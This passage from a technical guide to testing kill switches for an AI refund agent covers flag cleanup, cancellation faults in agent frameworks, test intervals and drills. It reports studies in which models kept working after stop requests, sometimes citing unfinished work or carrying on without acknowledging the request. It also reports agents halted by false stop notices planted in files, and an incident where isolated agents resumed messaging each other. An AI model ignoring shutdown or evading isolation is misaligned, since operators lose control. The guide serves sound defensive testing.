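| `refund_by_photo` | Photo evidence of damage | Web team | On for 10%, last week | Today | Set an expiry date |

A 90-day rule would select nine of these ten flags, including all four kill switches. CloudBees' seven-day rule would select three of the kill switches and miss `apology_wording_test`. That experiment ended months ago, but its flag looks active because it still returns two different values.

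No program has read the fourth kill switch, `email_tool_enabled`, for four months, because engineers moved email into a new service and forgot to add the check there. The team needs to reconnect the flag, even though it looks like the safest one to delete. If the team had deleted every flag that looked unused, it would have lost the evidence of the fault.

The opposite mistake is keeping a flag because it sounds like a safety measure. The payments team calls `old_payment_gateway` its emergency fallback, but the contract with that payment company ended 18 months ago. Turning the flag on today would only make refunds fail. Before marking any flag as permanent, the team should work out what would happen if someone used it now.

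The team then marks the four kill switches as permanent and writes a runbook for each. It could also store them separately from its temporary flags so that a cleanup tool can't remove them. GitLab generally tells its developers to use application settings instead of feature flags for anything long-lived. The team could do the same, as long as a changed setting still reaches the running agents quickly.

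Every temporary flag gets an expiry date. GitLab measures a flag's maximum lifespan from its introduction, so a slow rollout doesn't extend the deadline. Hodgson describes teams that use "time bombs", which make a test fail or stop the program from starting if a flag is still there after its expiry date. A failing test is better for the refund agent, because stopping the program from starting would cause an outage over a forgotten flag. Some teams also cap the total number of flags, so a developer who has reached the cap must remove an old flag before adding a new one. The shop should leave its kill switches out of that count, or a developer in a hurry may delete the kill switch that looks least used.

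Developers can prepare a flag's removal while they still remember how the feature works. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019), a survey of practices, describes writing a flag and the change that deletes it at the same time. GitLab lets developers store such a change beside the flag's definition, and its cleanup tool applies it later.

### Removing a flag completely

For an existing backlog, GitLab's *Feature flag lifecycle* recommends starting with the flags whose default has been right for longest, regardless of their age. The shop would begin with `old_payment_gateway`, which has been correctly off for two years. The same plan requires developers to delete the old code path as well as the flag. Otherwise the code for the previous payment company would stay on the servers, as Power Peg did.

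The team has to remove the code that uses the flag before deleting the flag's stored setting. If the team deletes the setting first, any server that still reads it will fall back on a default value. In GitLab's production system, a flag without a definition reads as off. With that default, deleting the setting for `new_refund_form` too early would bring back the old form. GitLab tells developers to remove all references to the flag and its definition, deploy that change everywhere, and only then delete the stored record.

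Some flags have to be removed more slowly because old and new code run side by side during a release. If `courier_lookup_v2` also changed the format of saved delivery records, a server running the old code might fail to read records saved by the new code. For flags that affect stored data, GitLab spreads the work over three releases. In the shop's case, the first would make every server able to read both formats, the second would move everything to the new format, and the third would delete the flag and the old code.

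The team should also search beyond the agent's own code. GitLab warns that separate programs may keep requesting a flag after it has been removed, which can cause anything from a small display fault to an incident that affects customers. At the shop, the overnight payment job is the obvious place to look.

Once a flag is gone, nobody should use its name again. The shop can keep a list of retired names and have an automated test reject any new flag that matches one. When GitLab updates the format of certain cached text, it gives each update a new flag with the version number in its name, so a setting left over from the previous update can't carry into the next.

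`agent_pause` already has two meanings, so the team creates a new flag called `large_refund_review`. It turns the new flag on before deploying the code that reads it, because otherwise large refunds would skip human review for a while. When every server has the new code, the team retires `agent_pause`.

To confirm a removal, the team checks the software version on all ten workers, as it does before turning on a new flag. It also checks the settings service's log for any reads of the old flag. It has to watch the log for longer than the longest gap between runs of any program that might use the flag. If the overnight payment job used to read the flag, an afternoon with no reads is not long enough.

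Finally, the team tests each remaining flag both on and off. GitLab expects both states to work as long as the flag exists, and tells developers to test by hand any state that the automated tests don't cover. But its main test environment turns every flag on by default. In a similar environment, the shop's tests would run with all four kill switches in their normal position, so they could all pass without ever stopping the agent. The team also needs tests that turn each switch off and check what stops.

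The cleanup makes these tests much more practical. When `refund_by_photo` reaches its expiry date, only the four kill switches and `large_refund_review` will remain. These five flags have 32 possible combinations instead of 1,024, so at five minutes each the team can test all of them in under three hours.

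## Deciding what counts as stopped

Checking that the dashboard shows every agent as stopped is a poor way to judge a shutdown test, although it is the easiest. This is because a dashboard usually displays what the harness has recorded about its own runs, and a tool can keep working after the harness has closed the run that started it.

### A refund that arrives after the stop

At 14:00:00 the online shop's agent asks for a £45 refund. The harness starts the refund tool, which has to fetch a delivery record from the courier's slow website before it sends the refund to the payment company. At 14:00:05 the on-call engineer turns off `refund_agent_enabled`. This copy of the agent rereads the setting one second later, so the harness cancels the run and the dashboard shows the copy as stopped.

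The refund tool is still waiting for the courier's delivery record. The record arrives at 14:00:20, the tool sends the refund, and the payment company pays it a second later. That payment is a late effect, because it happens 15 seconds after the dashboard showed a successful stop. The shop's own log may never include the payment, since the harness closed the run at 14:00:06 and is no longer waiting for the tool's response.

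The engineer acted while there was still time to prevent this payment. Khan judges an action at its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer take it back. This refund reached that point at about 14:00:20, when the tool sent the request. If the engineer had turned off the flag just after that, the shop could not have recalled the money. The harness could at best have shown one refund as outstanding instead of showing the agent as stopped.

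### Six frameworks tested without a model

Khan turned the everyday meaning of "stop" into four conditions that a test can check:

- While a run waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- Resuming a run does not repeat an action.
- Once the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

Khan's test programs contain no language model, so the results depend only on the framework's code and are repeatable. Each program is a very small workflow designed to break one condition. Where a real agent would make a payment or send an email, the program adds a line to a log. Khan decided what would count as a violation before running each program.

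The table gives Khan's results for cancellations, timeouts and resumed runs.

| Framework and version | Cancelled, tool on a worker thread | Cancelled, tool as a coroutine | Timeout | Action before a pause, after resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect | Ran twice |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Late effect | No result | Stopped | Ran once |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect | Ran once |
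| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Late effect | Stopped | Stopped, or refused at setup | Ran once |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Late effect | No result | Reported only after the action | No result |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Does not apply | Late effect | Late effect | Ran twice |

All five Python frameworks let a cancelled tool finish if it was running on a worker thread. The timeout results vary more. The OpenAI framework does not let developers set its timeout on a tool it could not interrupt, so they learn about the problem before the agent runs.

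CrewAI reports a timeout only after the tool has finished. The tool's action then takes effect after the deadline, but it is not strictly a late effect, because the caller had not yet been told that anything had stopped. The shop should therefore record both the number of late effects and the time from the order to stop until the last action took effect. If it counted only late effects, it could bring the number to zero by making its dashboard slower to report a stop.

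The last column matters when the shop turns the agent back on. Both versions of LangGraph restart an interrupted step from its beginning. If a step issues a refund and then pauses for a supervisor to approve an email, resuming it can issue the refund again. A stop test should end with a list of completed actions, because restarting safely depends on it.

A pause for approval is even weaker than a cancellation. Five of the six frameworks can ask a human to approve an action before it runs, and all five let other actions in the same step run during the pause. If the agent requests a refund and a customer email together, it can send an email promising the refund while the supervisor is still deciding. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 due in later steps did.

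Khan also ran live models on three tasks likely to trigger this fault, and an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, models mostly made consequential calls one at a time, so the fault is probably much rarer in ordinary use. But the frameworks do not enforce this, so an operator who treats "paused" as "stopped" is relying on the models to make those calls one at a time.

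### Why a worker thread outlives cancellation

A developer can write the refund tool in two ways that look almost the same. The first is a coroutine, a function that hands control back to the program whenever it has to wait:

```
async def refund(order):
    record = await fetch_delivery_record(order)
    await send_refund(order, record)
```

The second is an ordinary function, which the harness runs on a worker thread so that one slow call doesn't hold up every other conversation:

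```
def refund(order):
    record = fetch_delivery_record(order)
    send_refund(order, record)
```

If the harness cancels the coroutine while it is waiting for the courier's delivery record, Python raises an error at that point instead of returning the record. The function ends there, before the line that sends the refund.

Cancellation does not stop the ordinary function, because the operating system runs its thread separately and Python has no safe way to end a thread from outside. The harness can only stop waiting for the thread's result. When the delivery record arrives, the thread still runs the next line and sends the refund.

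JavaScript has no such split, but in Khan's test it gave the same result as a Python thread. A JavaScript program can signal work to stop, but it cannot interrupt work that does not respond to the signal.

Rewriting every tool as a coroutine would help the shop but would not solve the whole problem. If the cancellation arrives while the coroutine is waiting for the payment company's reply, the coroutine ends at once, but the company already has the request and may well pay it. Khan's log had no such gap between sending an action and completing it, so "Stopped" in the table slightly overstates what cancellation would achieve with real payments.

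For a tool running in a thread, the simplest fix is to check for a stop just before each action with outside consequences. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across different machines, tested this on jobs that each wrote 12 entries in sequence and were cancelled after the third. Jobs that checked for cancellation before every write stopped there, while jobs without the check wrote all 12 entries, eight or nine of them after the system had responded to the cancellation. The experiment had only 24 runs and did not measure how much the checks slow down a normal job.

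Companies that want more reliable agents sometimes use Temporal, a system that records each completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same kinds of tests on it. As designed, Temporal did not repeat a completed action after a restart. But a blocking tool still took effect after its caller had received the cancellation, and so did a tool that overran its timeout. A tool that regularly sent Temporal a progress signal, called a heartbeat, detected the cancellation and stopped without acting.

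Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative, so these results are consistent with it. A company moving its agents to Temporal would still need to add heartbeats to its slow tools and test them.

Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate. A tool must request permission from SoundGate just before each outside action, and once a run is cancelled, SoundGate denies all of that run's requests. In the shop's case, it would have denied the refund at 14:00:20. SoundGate blocked the failures that Khan found in all six frameworks. However, it only works for actions that pass through it, and it cannot recall an action it has already allowed.

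### How far these results carry

Khan is the only author and is also proposing a remedy, so independent replication would be valuable. The test programs are deliberately minimal, so they show that the failures can happen but not how often they do. The results are also specific to the versions tested, and Khan hopes the developers will fix some of the failures.

There are also reasons to take the results seriously. Khan reran every test in at least three environments with identical results, and found 13 relevant user reports of problems on public issue trackers, two of them about cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after a cancellation or a timeout. Khan's own timeout test of LlamaIndex found no fault, so a team should test its own tools even when the table shows a good result.

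In a separate example from November 2026, Joshi's interrupted command kept running for about 30 seconds. The harness waited for the command and then exited with code 0, which by convention means success, so a monitoring script that checked only the exit code would have recorded a normal run. In another of Joshi's tests, the harness reported that a command had exceeded its three-second limit, but the command continued, completed its change, and kept the harness busy for 45 seconds.

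When Joshi's harness crashed, by contrast, the command stopped too in all three runs. A crash therefore stopped the work more reliably than the stop control did in this harness. The tests covered only Joshi's own harness, in one mode and with very few runs, so the result may not hold for others.

### Asking the model to stop

Some stop controls send the model a message and rely on it to comply. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this on an agent doing a routine job, which was to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs and then write a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice telling it to halt, issue no more commands and report back.

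GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. On average they ran about two and a half more commands, which was most of the remaining work. In half of the runs the notice came at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half it came as a message in the conversation, and the agents mentioned it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice came in a command's output.

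Munirathinam then had the harness end the loop as soon as the notice appeared. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas the same models stopped in only 28 of 120 runs when the notice was a request. Munirathinam acknowledges that this result is true by construction, because a model gets no further turn once the loop has ended. The runs did test whether the stopping code worked with each model's way of calling tools. Munirathinam used mock tools and counted new actions after the halt, so the runs could not show whether a slow real tool would have kept running.

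Most of these models are now out of date. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones by inserting stop requests into recorded agent sessions and examining how each model responded. The 63,000 tests used six different requests, and the agent could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator.

| | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check |
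|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

These figures are for command-line tasks, where Biyani and colleagues found the most non-compliance. With the signature check, the average non-compliance rate across all seven models was 3.6% on those tasks, 0.8% on a set of programming tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The runs without the check came from a smaller, earlier experiment with 300 responses per model on each set of tasks, so small differences between the columns mean little.

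The newer models seem far more likely to stop than GPT-4o was, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. But a company can't assume a model will obey an ordinary text message just because it obeys a signed one. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5 complied with every signed request but ignored or refused nearly a quarter of the unsigned ones.

Some of that caution is useful, because a model that obeys any stop request it reads is also a problem. When the researchers placed false stop requests in files that the agents read, Fable 5 stopped in one of 32 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26.

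In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason for not complying. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that ordered it to terminate as a reason to apply its fix quickly.

Non-compliance can also be hard to spot. In 77% of the non-compliant responses without the signature check, the agent neither stopped nor registered a refusal or a request for delay. It usually carried on with the task. An alarm triggered only by refusals would have missed these cases.

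The shop cannot use a model's agreement to stop as its pass criterion, even if the model always agrees. Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that the models proposed and recorded only the models' responses. They note that a reply agreeing to terminate does not establish that a process has shut down for good. The model may agree to stop at 14:00:06 while the refund tool is still waiting for the courier.

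### Other work that continues

A stopped agent may already have passed work to other agents. In one of *Airlock*'s experiments, a planning agent gave a smart-home assistant a faulty schedule, and the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. Even with the planner's output blocked at that point, the assistant sent 13 faulty lamp commands per run after the alarm, the same number as with no intervention.

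Across seven other test workflows, agents had issued only one of the 76 preventable harmful actions by the time of the alarm. The other 75 would come from work that had not yet begun, so clearing a queue would not have prevented them either. The engineer at the shop therefore has to stop the helper agents as well as the agent that started them, and hold the overnight payment job as well as empty its queue.

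New agents can also restart the unwanted activity. *Airlock* describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages. Staff halted the experiments and wiped the repository the agents had been using, but within two days newly started agents were exchanging messages again. A test that ended when the last running agent stopped would have recorded a success.

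Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Serving a Revisable World* that cancelling a request to a model can leave output in a buffer, and that this output must not go on affecting the application. Their system first withdraws the old request's permission to publish anything, then winds down its remaining work. In the shop's case, a leftover reply could contain a refund call, so after a stop the harness must send no new requests and discard any replies that still arrive.

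A tidy log can make it harder to tell whether a tool has actually stopped. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that passes cancellations on to the tools that support them and records an end event for every call that completes, fails or gets cancelled. This makes the log easier to follow, but for a tool that does not support cancellation, a "cancelled" entry might mean only that the harness has stopped waiting.

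### A pass checklist for the shop

*Airlock* judged its runs by the records of the systems that received the actions, not those of the software that ran the agents. A shutdown drill should do the same, and the check must not depend on the agent or anything the agent can change.

| Check | Where the shop looks | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| No new tool call | Requests reaching the payment, email and order systems, including refused ones | None starts after the reported stop |
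| No new model request | The model provider's usage records | None after the reported stop |
| Late effects counted | The payment company's and mail server's records | Zero |
| Helpers stopped | Requests from the helpers' accounts, and the list of running processes | No helper is active and none starts |
| Queues and scheduled jobs held | The queue, and payments after the overnight job's usual start time | Nothing leaves the queue |
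| Credentials refused | A harmless lookup that a tester makes with the agent's credentials on each service | Every service refuses it |

The team should agree on these conditions before the drill, as Khan did before each test. Otherwise it will be tempted to excuse whatever goes wrong. The team may decide to let certain actions already under way finish, for example because a half-finished refund would be worse than a completed one. That is reasonable as long as the harness shows the agent as "stopping" until those actions are done.

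The first check counts refused requests because withdrawing credentials can hide a fault in the harness. If the payment company rejects 20 refund attempts after the stop, no money moves, but some copies of the agent are still running.

A stop test proves very little if the agent was idle. The drill should begin with a refund in progress, an approval request on screen, a helper at work and an item in the overnight queue. Joshi recommends stopping a harness at several moments, such as while the model is writing, while a tool is running and while the harness is waiting to retry a failed request. After the stop, someone should click "Allow" on the open approval request and confirm that nothing happens.

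Some faults depend on timing and appear only occasionally. Joshi reports that one stop test failed once in ten runs for no reason the author could find, and suggests repeating tests about thirty times for the moments most prone to timing faults. That many repetitions is practical for an automated test but not for a drill with people.

The team should also check the records. If the payment company's report shows no refunds after the stop, it should still show refunds from just before the stop. Otherwise the team may be looking at the wrong account. Clocks also differ between companies, so the shop should number every tool call and match those numbers against the payment records. Joshi describes a test that wrongly counted requests as coming after a stop when they had arrived in the same millisecond as the stop.

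The team has to keep watching for longer than its slowest tool can run, and until after the overnight job usually starts. The detailed timings belong in the drill plan.

Each check can pass, fail or remain unknown. *Airlock*'s software similarly returns "indeterminate" when a confirmation is missing and keeps every hold in place until the confirmation arrives. Unknown results may be common in large systems. In a test with 63 agents, none of 22 runs reached a confirmed stop, and only one run had no harmful actions after the alarm. For the shop, an unknown result should mean the switch has not yet passed.

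Suppose the engineer turns off the flag at 14:00:00 and the dashboard shows all 40 copies as stopped at 14:01:00. The payment company's records show ten refunds during that minute and one more at 14:01:15. At 2 a.m. the overnight job pays four large refunds from the queue. The ten refunds measure how slowly the setting reached the agents, and the other five are late effects. The switch fails, and the team must change the refund tool to check for a stop just before it sends money and the overnight job to read the flag.

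## Deciding how often to test the switch

The shop's team fixes the refund tool and the overnight job, runs the test again, and every check passes. The switch worked that afternoon, but the next release or an expired login could break it, so the team has to decide how long to rely on a pass before testing again.

Engineers who maintain standby equipment have a formula for this. It needs only the rate of hidden failures, r, and the test interval, T, which is the time between tests of the same switch.

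### How the risk grows between tests

Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate of r per month, tests catch every fault, and the team repairs each one immediately. The probability that a switch still works t months after passing a test is then e^(-rt), where e is about 2.718. The probability that it has failed is 1 - e^(-rt), which rises from zero until the next test.

The team can't know when it will need the switch, so the useful figure is the average of that chance over the whole interval. Integrating 1 - e^(-rt) from 0 to T and dividing by T gives:

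```
average chance of being broken = 1 - (1 - e^(-rT)) / (rT)
```

In *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010) give a general formula for safety systems with several components, and the formula here is the one-component case. Zio (2024) gets the same result in *Availability of Systems* by working out what share of the interval the component spends broken. When rT is small, the formula comes to roughly rT/2, because a fault that arises between two tests starts, on average, about halfway through the interval and so lasts for about half of it.

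The table uses r = 0.1 a month, which means one hidden failure every ten months on average. That rate is only an illustration.

| Test interval | Average chance that the switch is broken | Chance just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 1% | 2% |
| Month | 5% | 10% |
| Quarter | 14% | 26% |
| Half-year | 25% | 45% |
| Year | 42% | 70% |
| Three years | 73% | 97% |

The shortcut rT/2 works well in the top half of the table but gives 60% for yearly tests and an impossible 180% for tests every three years. At this failure rate, a switch untested for three years is 97% likely to be broken. Knight Capital's Power Peg code went seven years without a retest.

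A team can also use the shortcut in reverse to choose a test interval. If it will accept an average chance p that the switch is broken, it should test about every 2p/r months. For p = 5%, that means testing monthly if r is 0.1 and every five months if r is 0.02.

Another approach is to weigh the cost of testing against the cost of a failed stop. If a test costs c, a failed stop costs L, and the team needs the switch d times a month, the total monthly cost is about c/T + dLrT/2. This is lowest when T is the square root of 2c/(dLr). Suppose a test takes £500 of staff time, a failed stop would cost the shop £50,000, and the shop needs the switch once every two years. With r = 0.1, the cheapest interval is about 2.2 months. The estimate of r, which is mostly a guess, can be wrong by a factor of four and the interval will be wrong only by a factor of two, because the formula takes a square root.

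Some risks don't shrink with more frequent testing. Zio adds a term for the chance that the component fails at the moment someone uses it, and another for the chance that the last test left it disabled by mistake. Tests can also do other harm, so testing more often is not always better.

A second way to stop the agent can lower the risk more than extra tests of the first. The shop can stop refunds by turning off the flag or by revoking the payment key. If each method breaks independently at r = 0.1 and the team tests both on the same day every quarter, both are broken at once 2.4% of the time, compared with 14% for one method alone. Testing them six weeks apart lowers this to 1.6%, because the two methods are then never both close to the end of a test interval. These figures leave out faults that break both methods together, such as a failure of the login system.

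### Tests that miss some faults

In practice, a quick test can miss faults, although the discussion so far has assumed that every test finds them all. Turning off the flag and checking that refunds stop, for example, would miss a payment key that nobody can revoke or a helper agent that keeps running. A chart from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that the chance of standby equipment failing drops after each test but not to zero, because some kinds of fault remain untested and the test itself may have introduced new ones.

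Brissaud and colleagues handle this by splitting the failure rate in two. Partial tests find a fixed share of the faults, and the rest stay hidden until a full test that finds everything. Suppose r is 0.02 a month, the shop's quarterly tests catch 80% of faults, and every 24 months it carries out a full overhaul, in which it tests every link of the shutdown. The shortcut gives:

- For the faults that quarterly tests catch, 0.016 × 3/2 = 2.4%.
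- For the faults that they miss, 0.004 × 24/2 = 4.8%.

The total is 7.2%, or 6.9% by the exact formula. The missed fifth of the faults accounts for two-thirds of the risk, because each one can stay hidden for up to two years.

The team would reduce the total more by doing overhauls more often than by running more quick tests. Running the quick test monthly instead of quarterly lowers the total from 7.2% to 5.6% and adds sixteen quick tests every two years. Keeping the quarterly test and doing the overhaul every year lowers the total to 4.8% and adds one overhaul every two years. If the team never does an overhaul, the faults that the quick test misses keep building up, however often it runs that test.

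A quick test may catch fewer than the assumed 80% of faults. In a worked example on oxygen sensors, Brissaud and colleagues count 16 failures found in quarterly partial tests (visual inspections and some electronic checks) and 35 found in yearly full tests. They estimate that a partial test could detect only 42% of faults. If the shop's quick test also caught only 42%, its switch would be broken about 14% of the time instead of 7%.

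### How little a few passes prove

Passing four quarterly tests in a row can't rule out a failure rate of about 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. A switch that fails 53% of its tests still has about a 5% chance of passing four in a row (0.47 to the fourth power).

The team needs 59 passes in a row to bring that limit down to 5%, since 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05. With quarterly tests this takes almost 15 years, and by then the early passes come from software the shop no longer runs.

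An automated test that runs every night reaches 59 passes in two months, but those passes are evidence only about the parts the script uses, which don't include the on-call engineer's login. The calculation also treats each pass as separate evidence. If the shop changes nothing for two months, most of the 59 runs will repeat the first, although they may still expose a fault that depends on timing.

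The calculation leaves out everything else the team knows, such as how simple the stop code is and who has reviewed it. An engineer might reasonably trust a simple switch after it passes four tests, but mostly because they understand the design, and they would need to reconsider that trust whenever the design changed.

### Failure data from other standby systems

The best data come from the emergency diesel generators at American nuclear power plants, which have to start when a plant loses its normal power supply. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) counts 282 failures in 105,430 attempts to start the main group of these generators between 1998 and 2022, or about one in 374. Once started, they failed to take up their load and run for the first hour in 303 of 91,980 attempts.

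Over 95% of these demands are typically tests, so Ma checked whether the tests predict what happens in a real emergency. From 2003 to 2022, the generators were needed 597 times because a plant's safety equipment had lost power, and they started every time. The test-based rates predicted 1.3 failures. Zero failures is consistent with that prediction, but the sample is too small to show that the generators do better in emergencies than in tests.

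There are 234 of these generators. If that number has stayed about the same, each one started about 18 times a year, or roughly every three weeks. Even if every failed start came from a fault that had developed since the previous start, r would be only about 0.004 a month. With yearly tests, a generator with that fault rate would be unable to start about 2.4% of the time.

A narrow test can also miss most failures. Another 263 failures occurred after the generator had been running for more than an hour, bringing the total to 848. A test that only started the engine could have found about a third of them. Checking that the settings page shows a flag as "off" is a similarly narrow test. Staff also could not count on a quick repair, since Ma reports that they did not recover from about 14 of every 15 failures.

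A nuclear plant's generators are a poor guide to r for software, because their owners maintain them under strict regulation and rarely change the design. GitLab's database backups are more like a kill switch in these respects. On 31 January 2017, a GitLab engineer deleted most of the company's main database after mistaking one server for another. The engineer stopped the command after a second or two, but by then only 4.5 of about 300 gigabytes remained.

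The team then found that its regular backup files were only a few bytes long. GitLab explained at the time that the backup program was the wrong version for the database. Voss, in the blog series *Tales from the Bare Metal*, writes that none of GitLab's five backup mechanisms had been working. The receiving server had also rejected the emails that should have warned staff, because GitLab had not signed them for DMARC, a standard for verifying an email's sender.

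GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot the same engineer had made about six hours earlier for other work. It still lost several hours of changes, which it estimated had affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. One test restore would have exposed the empty backups. GitLab now automatically restores a random snapshot of its stored code to a new disk and checks that recent changes are there.

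GitLab's case shows that several standby controls can be broken at once in a competent software company, but we can't estimate a failure rate from it. The case is well known because the backups failed, and nobody has counted the companies whose backups worked.

Meta has software switches that are much more like an agent's kill switch. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that turns off less important features of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger when servers are close to overload. Meta tests these switches every week for 5 to 15 minutes on a small number of servers, and every quarter on all users. It also tests several products together, because a real emergency might require that. Meta had used the system to avert or limit dozens of real overloads in three years, so its staff had far more practice than most operators of an agent's kill switch. The paper measures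 how much computing power the switches save and how users respond, which doesn't tell us how often a switch turns out to be broken.

No one seems to have published a failure rate for software kill switches, either for AI agents or for other programs. Any value of r for a new switch is therefore an assumption, including the 0.1 and 0.02 used here.

The shop can replace the assumed failure rate with an estimate from its own records. Brissaud and colleagues estimate the rate by dividing the number of failures found by the components' total time in service. If the shop tests its four kill switches monthly for a year and finds three failures, the estimated rate is three in 48 switch-months, or about 0.06 a month. The 95% confidence range runs from about 0.013 to 0.18, so the testing interval that keeps the average risk at 5% could be from two and a half weeks to almost eight months. A cautious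 team would start near the short end and lengthen the interval as evidence comes in. Even if the shop finds no failures in those 48 switch-months, it can't rule out a rate of 0.06.

### Testing after changes

A good objection to all of this is that code doesn't wear out or corrode as a diesel engine does. If nobody changes the software or anything around it, a switch that worked on Monday will almost certainly work on Friday. A constant monthly failure rate therefore seems to be the wrong model, and a team should test after changes instead of on a fixed schedule.

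The formula still holds despite the first part of this objection. Suppose the shop makes 20 changes a month that could affect the switch, and each has a 0.5% chance of breaking it. Hidden failures then occur at a rate of 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 a month, and the calendar is a rough way to count changes, though a poor one when they come in bursts. A team that moves its agent to a new settings service the day after a quarterly test would go almost three months without knowing whether the switch still worked.

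The advice to test after changes is right, and safety engineers already follow it. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), a guide to safety systems for particle accelerators and other large physics machines, treats new safety software as a major modification, which requires a full acceptance test. An agent company that releases code several times a day can't run a full drill each time. It can run an automated test on every release and save the full drill for changes to the shutdown itself, such as a new harness or a new way of storing credentials.

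Releases are only one kind of change that can break a switch. The shop's list might look like this:

| What changes | Example | Test to run straight away |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A new version of the harness or the refund tool | Turn each kill switch off in a copy of the system and check that the right actions stop |
| Permissions | A new engineer joins the on-call rota | Have that engineer log in and stop one copy of the agent |
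| Tools | The agent gains a tool for sending store credit | Start a call to the new tool, stop the agent, and check whether the customer receives the credit |
| Vendors | The payment company lets access tokens last an hour instead of five minutes | Revoke a test token and time how long it keeps working |

Calendar tests are still necessary because a team can only test after a change that it notices. The payment company may change its tokens without telling customers, and a certificate can expire without anyone doing anything. GitLab's backups failed because of a version mismatch that its staff had not noticed.

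*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* makes a similar distinction. It says safety logic on industrial controllers needs no regular test of its own if the owner strictly controls every change, but it still recommends a full test of the whole system, citing a Shell standard that sets the interval at 8 to 12 years. It recommends yearly tests for logic that has no built-in diagnostics and is easy to change. An agent's kill switch is much closer to the second case, and it depends on outside companies whose changes the operator doesn't control.

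Calendar tests and tests after changes work well together. Suppose that r is 0.1, that 70% of hidden failures come from changes the shop knows about, and that it catches all of those by testing straight away. The remaining rate is 0.03 a month. A quarterly calendar test then leaves the switch broken about 4% of the time, compared with 14% for the quarterly test alone. In practice the tests after changes will miss some faults, so the true figure would fall between 4% and 14%.

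### The intervals that AWS recommends

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes test intervals for companies that run AI agents. Its *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* covers technical failures, and its *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* covers the written procedures that staff follow when an agent fails.

| Practice | Interval | What happens |
|---|---|---|
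| Tests in the release process | Every release | A failed test blocks the release |
| Fault-injection experiments | At least monthly | Engineers cause limited failures outside production, such as a lost network connection |
| Tabletop exercises | Quarterly | Operators talk through the written steps without carrying them out |
| Game days | Quarterly | The operations team responds to deliberate failures in a production-like system |
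| Full drills | Twice a year | Operators carry out the manual procedures outside production |

This pattern is sensible because the easier tests run more often and the release tests cover code changes. AWS says that monthly experiments are the minimum needed to stop faults from building up, but it gives no data for this. With r = 0.1, the formula gives about a 5% chance that a fault only the monthly experiments can find would be present at any given time, and a 25% chance for a fault only the full drills can find.

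AWS designed these exercises mainly for an agent that has stopped working, so in the full drills staff practise doing the agent's job by hand. A company worried about an agent that won't stop has to add that scenario itself. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* does recommend kill switches for individual tools, and those switches belong on the same test schedule.

The other weakness is that almost everything in the table happens outside production. A copy of the shop's system has its own accounts, credentials and settings, so a drill there can't find faults in the real ones. These faults are like the fifth that tests missed in the earlier calculation, except that no overhaul ever finds them. Meta's quarterly tests on all users avoid this problem, and a smaller company can get some of the benefit by stopping a few live copies of its agent.

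The shop could therefore run the automated test on every release and every night, have a person stop one live copy each month, and test the whole shutdown every quarter. Whenever a change on its list happens, it would also run the tests listed for that change. The people who may need to use the switch should take turns doing the monthly test. At the shop, a login expires after 90 days without use. If two people take turns, each logs in about every 61 days, so both logins stay active. With three people, the gap is about 91 days, so each login would expire just before its owner's turn.

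## Planning and running a shutdown drill

The quarterly test of the whole shutdown takes more planning than anything else on the shop's schedule, because it needs several people and may switch off a service customers are using. Companies that run large websites learned to run such exercises long before AI agents existed, by breaking their own systems on purpose.

### Game days, DiRT and Chaos Monkey

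Amazon started its GameDay exercises in the early 2000s. Jesse Robbins, who designed them, had trained as a firefighter and borrowed the habit of regular drills from the fire service. Staff had a few months' notice that a data centre would go down, but they didn't know which one or exactly when. The organisers then cut the power. Some exercises also knocked out the monitoring tools that staff needed to respond.

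Google's reliability engineers founded a similar programme, Disaster Recovery Testing or DiRT, in 2006, according to *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes it as an annual exercise of several days that breaks live systems and excludes key experts and leaders. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. At the next drill more than 100 people found the plan, but the line could hold only 40. Nobody could have discovered that limit until the first problem was fixed, which is a good reason to repeat a drill after a repair.

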